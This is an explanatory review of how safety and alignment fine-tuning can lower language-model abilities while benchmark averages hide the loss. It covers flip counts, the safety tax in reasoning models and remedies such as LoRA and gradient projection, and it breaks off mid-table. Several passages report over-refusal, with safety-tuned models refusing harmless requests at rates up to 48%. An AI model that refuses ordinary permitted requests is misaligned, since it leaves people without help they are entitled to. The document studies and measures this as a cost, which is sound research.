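# Capability loss that benchmark averages hide after alignment fine-tuning, and whether item-level psychometrics can detect it

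## How can a model lose a skill while its average score stays the same?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages that all adjust the same weights, the numbers inside the network, so training aimed at one behaviour can unintentionally disturb another. Safety tuning, which is meant to reduce harmful outputs, carries this risk. Developers usually check for damage by comparing the model's average test score before and after tuning, but this comparison misses some losses because of the arithmetic of averaging.

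### From raw text to a safety-tuned model

In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a base model differs from one trained further, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

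The first of those later stages is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce them token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions.

Preference training comes next and shows the model which of several whole responses is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO needs neither a separate reward model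 nor a reinforcement-learning loop. SFT and preference training together make up alignment fine-tuning, the training after pretraining that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences.

Safety tuning uses the same methods on different data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that developers commonly use SFT, RLHF or DPO, alone or in sequence, with examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, mixes safety examples with general instructions for the SFT stage. For DPO, the model then samples three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, and a system instruction forces one further refusal. The paper also mentions that, unless developers add other material, short task requests in such data appear almost only alongside refusals. A model trained on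 that data might learn to refuse short requests even when they are harmless. Researchers call a fall in general performance caused by alignment fine-tuning the alignment tax, or the safety tax when safety tuning is the cause.

To study any one stage, researchers give the same test to the model just before that stage (the reference model) and just after it (the tuned model).

### Items and topline scores

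That test is normally a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, each with a scoring rule. A question and its scoring rule together are called an item. One abstract algebra item in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects, asks for the characteristic of the ring ℤ₃ × 3ℤ and offers 0, 3, 12 and 30 as answers. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the item as the model receives it, after several solved examples from the same subject. The model scores 1 for the right letter and 0 for any other.

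Other kinds of question need different scoring rules. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, score a school maths problem by reading the number after a final marker, and a programming task by running the model's code against tests with a five-second limit. Code that times out counts as wrong, even if it came close to passing.

The topline score is the average over all items in a benchmark or suite of benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, defines the usual figure as "the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items". The agency distinguishes this from accuracy on all similar questions, which the fixed set can only estimate. The arithmetic below needs only the fixed set because both models answer the same items. The topline score matters because, as Sheng and Lu remark,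 developers' new releases are judged almost entirely on average accuracy.

### What the average leaves open

Mark every item 1 or 0 for the reference model and again for the tuned model. Four outcomes are possible. Let *R* be the number of items right both times, *W* the number wrong both times, *L* the number lost (right before, wrong after) and *G* the number gained (wrong before, right after), with *N* items in all. Then

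$$\text{accuracy before} = \frac{R + L}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy after} = \frac{R + G}{N}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second removes *R*:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G - L}{N}.$$

The change in the topline score is the difference between gains and losses, so an unchanged score means only that gains (*G*) equal losses (*L*). Suppose both models get 800 of 1,000 items right, a topline score of 80.0%. The tuned model could have lost anywhere from zero to 200 items. If it lost 200, it gained every item the reference model got wrong and lost a quarter of those the reference model got right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore report losses and gains separately, as forgetting (*L*/*N*) and backward transfer (*G*/*N*). Their sum is the churn, the share of items whose result changes in either direction.

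In practice, a model can lose dozens of correct answers and gain about as many, leaving its average nearly flat. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 256 medical exam questions. They then tested it on 512 items from each of four science, common sense and arithmetic benchmarks not used in training. Averaged over the four benchmarks and two training runs, the model lost 3.56% of the items (roughly 73 of 2,048) and gained 3.61% (roughly 74), for a net change of +0.05 percentage points. Two runs of one small model are weak evidence for how large these losses and gains usually are, and some of the changes may be chance. The training was also medical, so the result has no direct bearing on safety tuning.

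Losses concentrated in one skill are worse than the same number spread evenly over a benchmark, but both lower the average by the same amount. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, with 50 for each of 20 skills, the reference model gets 800 right, including 40 of the 50 in one skill. After safety tuning, the model loses 12 items in that skill and gains 2, while across the other 950 items it loses 50 and gains 60. Its total is still 800, but its score in that skill has dropped from 40 to 30.

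| | Items | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The damaged skill | 50 | 40 | 12 | 2 | 30 | 80.0% → 60.0% |
| The other 19 skills | 950 | 760 | 50 | 60 | 770 | 80.0% → 81.1% |
| Whole benchmark | 1,000 | 800 | 62 | 62 | 800 | 80.0% → 80.0% |

One skill has dropped 20 points, but the average score has not changed. The gains that offset the loss are also hard to notice, because ten extra right answers spread over the other 19 skills come to about half an item per skill. Even the damaged skill's own score understates the loss, because its net fall of ten items combines twelve newly wrong answers with two newly right ones.

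Scoring the 20 skills in the table separately will reveal the fall only if the 20 labels are the right ones. If safety tuning had damaged, say, the handling of questions that mention poisons, the lost items might be scattered across chemistry, history, medicine and crime fiction, with a few in each, and no subject score would fall by much. Finding the pattern would require item-by-item results for both models. Every benchmark run produces these results, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the aggregate, a practice that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticises.

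### Small groups, small weights

A loss can also go unnoticed with no gains to offset it, if the items that would reveal it are few. Split the benchmark into groups *g*, where group *g* holds a share *w* of the items. The change in the topline score is the weighted sum of the changes in the groups:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \sum_g w_g \times (\text{change in group } g).$$

In the example above, the damaged skill has a weight of 0.05, so its 20-point fall lowers the topline score by one point, and gains in the other skills offset that loss. Suppose a different 1,000-item benchmark contains 20 items in Swahili, and tuning reduces the model's correct answers on them from 16 to 10. For Swahili speakers, accuracy falls by 30 points. The topline score falls by only 0.6 points, which most readers of a results table would overlook, and six more correct answers among the other 980 items would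 erase the drop.

Real benchmarks are about this lopsided. In the version of MMLU that Xie and colleagues analyse, with 13,232 items in 56 subjects, professional law has 1,534 items and college physics has 91. The median subject has 173. A fall of 20 points in professional law would lower the average over all items by 2.3 points, whereas the same fall in college physics would lower it by 0.14. Giving every subject equal weight would make each fall worth 0.36 points, so a loss in physics would be easier to see and a loss in law harder.

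A group with no items has a weight of zero, so a loss in it cannot affect the score. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *CapTrack*, where they trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Relative to the original model, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder English-language successor to MMLU, and by 0.7% on a standard test of instruction-following. Its multilingual robustness, which the researchers measure with tests such as school maths in several languages, fell by 16.4%. This example again does not test safety tuning, but a developer who looked only at the first two numbers would have seen no sign of the loss.

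### Why a gain does not repay a loss

Few people ask a model randomly chosen questions. They return with the same sorts of question and rely on the model where it has worked well for them, so they can be worse off after fine-tuning even if the average score is unchanged. The average is the right measure for someone who asks a randomly chosen question, because their chance of getting a right answer stays the same if the tuned model answers as many questions correctly as before.

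Harmon and colleagues point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Sheng and Lu give examples of lost skills from an upgrade between two generations of Qwen models, picked afterwards for illustration. Asked for the loudest animal, the older model correctly named the blue whale, while the newer one chose the howler monkey. The older model also correctly calculated a teacher's weekly takings as $7,425. The newer one answered $2,925, which is the total if you count one weekday instead of five.

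Users also learn when to trust a system, and an update can make what they learned wrong without warning. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then releases a version with 98% accuracy that makes new errors on elderly patients, but the doctor still trusts its advice about them.

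The researchers tested the idea with paid online workers, who sorted 150 objects as defective or sound with advice from a simulated assistant. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. The assistant began at 80% accuracy, so workers who accepted everything could expect to earn nothing, and they could profit only by learning which objects it got wrong. Halfway through, some workers received an assistant with 85% accuracy. Their results improved when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced new errors, they did worse than workers who had kept the old, less accurate assistant, because they had to learn its weak spots again. The game was artificial and the assistant was not a language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the same effect can occur wherever users learn from experience which errors to expect and an update changes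 them.

The items a model no longer gets right therefore need to be examined separately from the average. Identifying them does not explain the loss. The model may have lost the ability, it may be withholding an answer it could give, or it may be giving the right answer in a form that the scoring rule marks wrong.

Educational test designers have long had statistical methods for finding a question that is unfairly hard for one group of pupils, even when that group's average score matches another's. Item response theory (IRT) predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis looks for items that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability, and tests of measurement invariance check whether a whole test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. If we treat the reference model as one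 group and the tuned model as the other, these methods might pick out the skills that safety tuning has damaged. The questions are whether this works in practice and whether it finds anything that counting lost items or scoring each skill separately would miss. An obvious difficulty is that a single tuning run leaves only one model before and one after, while a school test has thousands of pupils in each group.

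## What does safety tuning cost, and which abilities fall?

Safety tuning often lowers benchmark scores. The loss can range from nothing to most of a model's maths score, depending on the training data, the model and how researchers run the tests. It also differs between abilities. One chat model with seven billion parameters lost 1.5 points on MMLU, while the number of questions it answered correctly on a test of factual recall fell by three-quarters.

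### Early reports of an alignment tax

The early evidence is about the alignment tax more than the safety tax, because it concerns RLHF as a whole, which trains for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. In 2022 OpenAI reported regressions in InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, and reduced them by adding pretraining-style updates to the reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues note that this kind of rehearsal needs more compute and adds settings to tune. A year later, OpenAI reported nearly equal exam averages for GPT-4 before and after RLHF. A large general loss of exam skill is therefore unlikely, but scores in single subjects could still have fallen.

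Lin and colleagues published the first broad study of capability loss from alignment fine-tuning in 2024. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found RLHF reduced models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Model averaging, or merging, which blends the weights from before and after RLHF, worked best of the remedies the study compared, but it reduced the loss without eliminating it.

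### Refusal training on reasoning models

The largest recorded losses of ability are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified version of the process DeepSeek used to make R1, in which developers first train a chat model to reason at length and then train it to refuse harmful questions. Instead of running the first stage, the team downloaded s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They ran the second stage using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

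They ran this second stage separately on two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!"), followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain several paragraphs of reasoning about the request before the refusal. They tested the models on AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 maths problems). They also gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

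| Model (all figures in %) | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, the reference model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Tuned on DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Tuned on SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

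DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also halved the average reasoning score and left the model scoring below the chat model it was derived from on all three tests. SafeChain lowered the average by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. AIME has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point drop on that test amounts to three questions. On MATH500, DirectRefusal's drop amounts to 214 of 500 questions, far too many to attribute to chance.

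The reference model and the tuned models differ only in the safety examples, so this experiment isolates the effect of safety data. The test is harsh, though, because the tuning data contained no ordinary tasks. DeepSeek's own final stage, by contrast, used reinforcement learning and trained for helpfulness and reasoning alongside safety. Huang and colleagues say their results may not carry over to safety tuning by reinforcement learning.

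Losing reasoning ability does not always make a model safer, either. LIMO-32B, another reasoning model built on the same Qwen model, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek lost only one point. The SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and the team guessed that training on text resembling a model's own output does less damage.

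Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a remedy based on that guess. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the results. They kept the original example where a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task. Training on the original DirectRefusal data cut the model's MATH500 score from 81.4% to 10.2%, while training on the rewritten data cut it to 65.6%. The average over four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with the original data and to 48.7% with the rewritten data. The safety average was 96.3% with the rewritten data, against 99.5% with the original. Rewriting may also have lengthened DirectRefusal's one-line thoughts, so it is hard to tell whether the familiar wording or the longer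 reasoning helped.

The remedy's benefit was less clear with STAR-1, a third safety dataset. Rewriting raised the four-benchmark average from 40.7% to 44.1% but lowered MMLU-Pro from 11.0% to 7.6%. That average weights each benchmark equally, although MMLU-Pro has 12,032 of the 14,049 questions. Weighted by question, accuracy falls from about 18.0% to 15.8%, so whether the remedy helped depends on the weighting. Most MMLU-Pro questions offer ten options, so guessing should score about 10%, yet the model scored 4.3% after training on R1-ACT, another safety dataset. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give answers that the scoring rule can parse, in which case its score is weak evidence of what it knows.

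### A chat model, benchmark by benchmark

Chat models that do not produce long reasoning show smaller losses, and in different abilities. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues measure the alignment tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before tuning minus its score after, so a positive number is a loss. An average would hide losses here too, but they also report each benchmark separately and ask readers to rely on those figures.

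Their reference models were already instruction-trained. The plain SFT and DPO runs then used only safety data, 10,000 examples with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini, so these runs also isolate safety tuning. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column shows gradient projection, a remedy explained in the next part. The averages are calculated here from the six rows above them.

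| Benchmark (all figures in %) | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | SFT with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 0.53 | 3.61 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.18 | 34.18 | 31.31 | 30.98 | 34.68 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.43 | 72.14 | 73.21 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.22 | 51.94 | 63.03 |
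| HHH (choosing helpful, honest, harmless replies) | 88.77 | 88.34 | 87.52 | 88.36 | 89.97 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading changes) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 74.60 | 66.92 | 69.72 |
| Average of the six | 56.9 | 53.7 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 55.7 |
| StrongReject (safety under attack) | 44.83 | 90.48 | 63.60 | 95.53 | 87.37 |

Under SFT, the average falls by 3.3 points. MMLU and HHH barely change and GPQA stays the same, but IFEval falls by 7 points and AdvGLUE by 8. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a required word count. It has 541 prompts, so the model followed about 38 fewer of them after tuning.

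When a model starts with a low score on a benchmark, even a large relative drop can have little effect on the average. On the full set of 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the model's score corresponds to about 144 correct answers before SFT and 34 after. This three-quarters loss lowers the six-benchmark average by only 0.4 points. SimpleQA gives no credit for declining to answer, so a model that has only learned to refuse could score lower without having forgotten anything.

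The paper's summary figure, "average gain", hides these changes because it combines safety with general ability. For the plain SFT run it is +33.91%, although none of the six general scores rose.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also scored lower on the same three benchmarks after SFT: SimpleQA fell from 1.90% to 0.72%, IFEval from 67.28% to 57.12% and AdvGLUE from 46.30% to 41.92%. GPQA and HHH rose by a point or two. DPO harmed this model far more than Qwen, lowering its IFEval score by 26 points, compared with one point for Qwen. Two models are too few to establish which abilities are generally at risk, but in both, MMLU, the benchmark developers are most likely to quote, was a poor guide to how the other scores changed after SFT.

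### Can developers avoid the tax?

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the capability loss to interference between objectives. At each training step, the safety gradient determines how the weights move to fit the safety examples better, and the same movement may worsen the fit to other tasks. Let *gᵢ* be the gradient of the error on a general task *i*. A small change Δθ in the weights changes that error by approximately ⟨*gᵢ*, Δθ⟩, the inner product of the two, so a change at right angles to *gᵢ* leaves the error almost unchanged.

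Their remedy removes the part of each safety gradient that points along such directions. It calculates one general gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. It then builds a matrix *U* of perpendicular unit directions that span the two, and trains with

$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U(U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}).$$

The directions go out of date as the weights change, so the method recalculates them every 30 steps during SFT. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the chosen examples, so developers have to know in advance which abilities to protect. SimpleQA, IFEval and MMLU return almost to their old levels or above, but AdvGLUE recovers only 0.2 of the 8 points it lost. AdvGLUE tests robustness to misleading text, which neither set of examples covered. In a separate test with DPO, protecting helpfulness alone left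 SimpleQA at 1.94%, while protecting truthfulness alone brought it to 3.17%.

Older remedies reduced safety or lowered scores on other benchmarks. Merging the weights after SFT brought Qwen's IFEval score back to 61.74% but lowered its StrongReject score from 90.48% to 66.65%. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data restored the SimpleQA score but lowered the GPQA score by more than 10 points, a loss that safety data alone had not caused.

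Another approach limits how much of the network can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* is the number of independent directions it can use. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, applied it to three DeepSeek reasoning models using DirectRefusal, the dataset behind the worst losses above. Full fine-tuning made the models safer and worse at reasoning. LoRA with a rank of only 1 made them about as safe and kept their scores in maths, science and coding close to the originals, with slight drops in a few cases. Since the data stayed the same, this is good evidence that refusal examples need not cause a large loss in reasoning.

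Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that refusing takes few directions, whereas full fine-tuning changes many and disturbs reasoning along the way. In a simplified linear model they proved that the damage from LoRA is at most roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{directions beyond those the new task needs}}{\text{effective number of directions the old skill uses}}.$$

A skill that uses few directions would then be easier to damage. They suggest that following simple instructions is such a skill. This would fit their finding that LoRA gave no good trade-off on a small instruction-tuned Qwen model, but they did not measure how many directions the skill uses. Sun and colleagues' results also fit, since LoRA lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score to 51.39%, further than full SFT did.

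*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax" on reasoning. The method uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety prompts, harmless prompts and reasoning problems, and corrects the safety gradient whenever it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. The paper defines the tax as the fall in expected score over a whole collection of reasoning tasks, and counts any rise as zero tax. Under this definition, a model that gets worse at coding has zero tax if it improves enough at maths.

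After safety tuning, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average over five benchmarks fell from 65.50% to 64.82%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. The six other training methods in the comparison also lowered that model's LiveCodeBench score. The 14-billion-parameter version gained half a point on average but lost 3 points on MMLU. The training included reasoning problems, so these figures do not isolate the effect of safety data. When the researchers removed those problems, the 7-billion model's LiveCodeBench score dropped further, to 30.13%.

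How much ability a model appears to lose from training on a safety dataset also depends on the experiment. In the study by Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B's score on MATH500 fell from 81.4% to 54.3% after training on STAR-1. In the SAVeR² comparison, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on MATH500 before training on STAR-1 and 90.4% after. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a similar problem in safety testing, where organisations use such different protocols and judges that their models are hard to compare.

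Some findings that safety tuning causes little or no loss of ability depend on which benchmarks the researchers chose. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports how scores on five benchmarks changed after four small models were safety-tuned with a method called ABS-Align. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points. Changes on the other four benchmarks ranged from −3.67 to +3.00 points, smaller than the twenty-odd-point swings seen in reasoning models. Every model's average across the five benchmarks rose, but without TruthfulQA, three of the four averages fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

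OpenAI has stronger evidence that alignment training can leave capabilities intact. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about risk. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The model with the new data scored higher on all four capability tests:

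| Test | Standard data | With 5% trait data | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically clear, but the other two changes could be zero or small losses. The new data taught judgement in difficult situations rather than blanket refusal, so the experiment does not test the refusal training that caused the damage in the earlier studies. It also compares two models trained side by side, so it does not show what either had lost since an earlier stage.

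Even so, the trait-trained model refused 2.7% of ordinary chat requests, compared with 1.5% for the model trained on standard data. Refusals of harmless requests can rise much further while a capability average barely changes. In *SAVeR²*, the original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused about 5% of harmless prompts, many of them worded to resemble harmful ones. It refused 48% after safety tuning without harmless examples, and adding such examples lowered this to 22%. The version that refused 48% has the same safety scores as the model in the capability comparison, whose average over five benchmarks fell by less than one point.

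## How do researchers measure forgetting now?

Researchers compare average scores on each task, count the individual answers that flip from right to wrong, or sort many tests into a taxonomy of capabilities and report the change in each capability. Flip counts reveal losses that gains offset in an average, and taxonomies cover behaviour that most benchmarks never test. However, lucky guesses inflate flip counts, and the scores within a taxonomy are still averages. Most of the evidence from these two methods concerns training other than safety tuning.

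### Task averages

The oldest measure comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Researchers record a model's accuracy on each earlier task before and after the new training, and count any fall as forgetting:

$$\text{forgetting on a task} = \max(\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after},\ 0).$$

The term "backward transfer" also comes from this field, where it meant the net effect, good or bad, of new training on an earlier task. Harmon and colleagues applied the term to single items and used it only for gains.

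Anyone with two sets of published scores can compare task averages, but these averages can hide losses on whole tasks as well as on individual questions within a task. Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 examples of the C-STANCE task, then tested it on four unrelated benchmarks. With one training setting, the average over the four fell by 2 points, while the worst of them fell by 9.6. With a much gentler setting, the average fell by only 0.1 points, but the model got about 3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

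Harmon and colleagues compared the old and new measures on Qwen2.5-7B and a version its developers had trained further on code. The coding model had forgotten little by the task-average measure. The item-level measure, corrected for guessing, showed that 9.5% of the logic questions had gone from right to wrong and 9.7% from wrong to right.

### Counting flipped answers

A flip count starts from the four outcomes that any item can have. Different research communities have named them differently:

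| Outcome | Before tuning | After tuning | Count | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Right | Right | *R* | Retention |
| Lost | Right | Wrong | *L* | Forgetting, negative flip |
| Gained | Wrong | Right | *G* | Backward transfer, positive flip |
| Never had | Wrong | Wrong | *W* | Non-acquisition |

The negative flip rate is usually the share of all *N* items that the model lost. Sheng and Lu use the same name for a different quantity, the share of initially correct items that it lost:

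$$\text{rate over all items} = \frac{L}{N}, \qquad \text{rate over initially correct items} = \frac{L}{R + L}.$$

Cho and colleagues report the complement of the second rate, *R*/(*R* + *L*), and call it Retention.

The choice of denominator matters most when the reference model scored poorly. In Sun and colleagues' safety-tuning experiment, Qwen went from about 144 correct SimpleQA answers to 34, so it must have lost at least 110. That is only 2.5% of all 4,326 items, but 76% of the items it had been getting right. The 76% figure is more relevant to someone who relied on those answers, while the 2.5% figure is better for measuring how much of the whole benchmark changed.

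### From image classifiers to language models

The negative flip rate comes from computer vision. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 introduced errors on 3%.

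A model cannot lose more items than it gets wrong, so negative flip rates tend to be lower on easy tests than on hard ones. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the rate by the value it would have if the two models' errors were unrelated:

$$\text{relative negative flip rate} = \frac{L/N}{\text{accuracy before} \times \text{error rate after}}.$$

If two smaller networks, each about 70% accurate, had made unrelated errors, the rate would have been 21.1%. The actual rate was 6.4%, which gives a relative rate of about 30%. The networks shared a design and training data and made many of the same mistakes.

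Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify text, then repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed. On a test of recognising paraphrases, accuracy stayed at 86.03%, but on 4.17% of the items the second version was wrong where the first had been right. When they moved to a larger BERT on a test of matching questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but the larger model lost 2.82% of the items in the same way, eight times the gain. The random-seed result also means that some flips in any comparison come from chance in training rather than the change under study.

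*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) later compared successive versions of open generative models fine-tuned on the same tasks. Going from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, from 72.74% to 72.91%. Yet 10.27% of all items went from right to wrong, about one in seven of those Llama 1 had answered correctly. This figure doesn't indicate how many items safety tuning loses, because Llama 2 was pretrained separately, whereas safety tuning starts from the reference model's own weights.

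MUSCLE also extends flip counting in two ways. One measure includes items where both model versions are wrong but choose different wrong options, because users may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake. Another handles summaries, which have no single right answer, by scoring each one for word overlap with a human-written summary and counting how many scores fell. With the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score rose from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Even a tiny drop counts as a flip, so Echterhoff and colleagues also report the average size of the drops.

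They then tried to prevent the losses by training a small add-on to the new model. The training pulls the combined model towards the old model's predictions wherever it gets the next token wrong, and towards the new model's elsewhere. On HellaSwag this cut Llama's negative flips by 40% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. It helped less when the new model was already much better than the old one, and for one pair of Microsoft's Phi models it slightly increased the flips.

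### Predicting which answers will be lost

If a signal that takes little compute could identify the items at risk, developers could check those first. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in six version updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. They treated one of the six, Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the models differ so much in ability. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, maths and programming.

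The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other signals measure how much the update changed the model, for example by comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same text. To test whether another signal improved the predictions, the researchers predicted losses from confidence alone, then from confidence and that signal together. They scored each set of predictions by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lost item as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

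No signal worked best everywhere. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On harder maths and on programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities often improved the prediction, but the most helpful signal depended on the update. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are uncertain because each update lost only 10 to 17 answers on HumanEval, the smaller of the two programming tests.

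The lost items were also not just those the old model had barely got right. The old model's low confidence predicted losses fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84 across the five main updates, but on HumanEval the scores were 0.44 to 0.64, close to guessing.

The new model's confidence also gave a good result on MMLU-Pro only when it was known which items the old model had answered correctly; otherwise, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This raised the HumanEval score by 1.8 points in one Gemma update, but elsewhere losing correct answers from the new model could cancel the benefit. None of the updates consisted of safety tuning alone. For now, the dependable way to find lost answers is to run both models on every item and score the results.

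### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can appear to forget an answer it never knew, because it guessed right before tuning and wrong afterwards. Harmon and colleagues try to correct for such flips using only the model's accuracy before and after tuning and the number of options, *k*. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random, and that its guesses before and after tuning are independent.

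Under that assumption, each lucky guess comes with *k* − 1 unlucky ones on average, so the share of items guessed correctly is the error rate divided by *k* − 1. With four options and 80% accuracy, the 20% of wrong answers imply 6.7% of lucky ones, leaving 73.3% that the model knew. The correction then estimates how much forgetting is due to chance, using *a* for accuracy:

$$\text{chance forgetting} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1} \times (1 - a_{\text{after}}).$$

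It subtracts this amount from the raw forgetting rate and sets any negative result to zero. Swapping "before" and "after" in the argument gives the same product for chance backward transfer, so the correction subtracts the same amount from losses and gains.

The paper illustrates this with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and the model loses 10% of the items. It gives the corrected loss as about 6%, but the formula gives 8%, because it subtracts only 2 points (6.7% × 30%).

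A larger problem shows up when the assumptions are followed through. Suppose a model really does know 73.3% of the answers before training and 60% after, learns nothing new, and guesses at random whenever it does not know. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, as in the paper's example, but the expected flips are different:

| Knowledge of the item | Share of items | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
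| Knew the answer both times | 60.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Knew it before, guessed after | 13.3% | 10% | 0 |
| Guessed both times | 26.7% | 5% | 5% |
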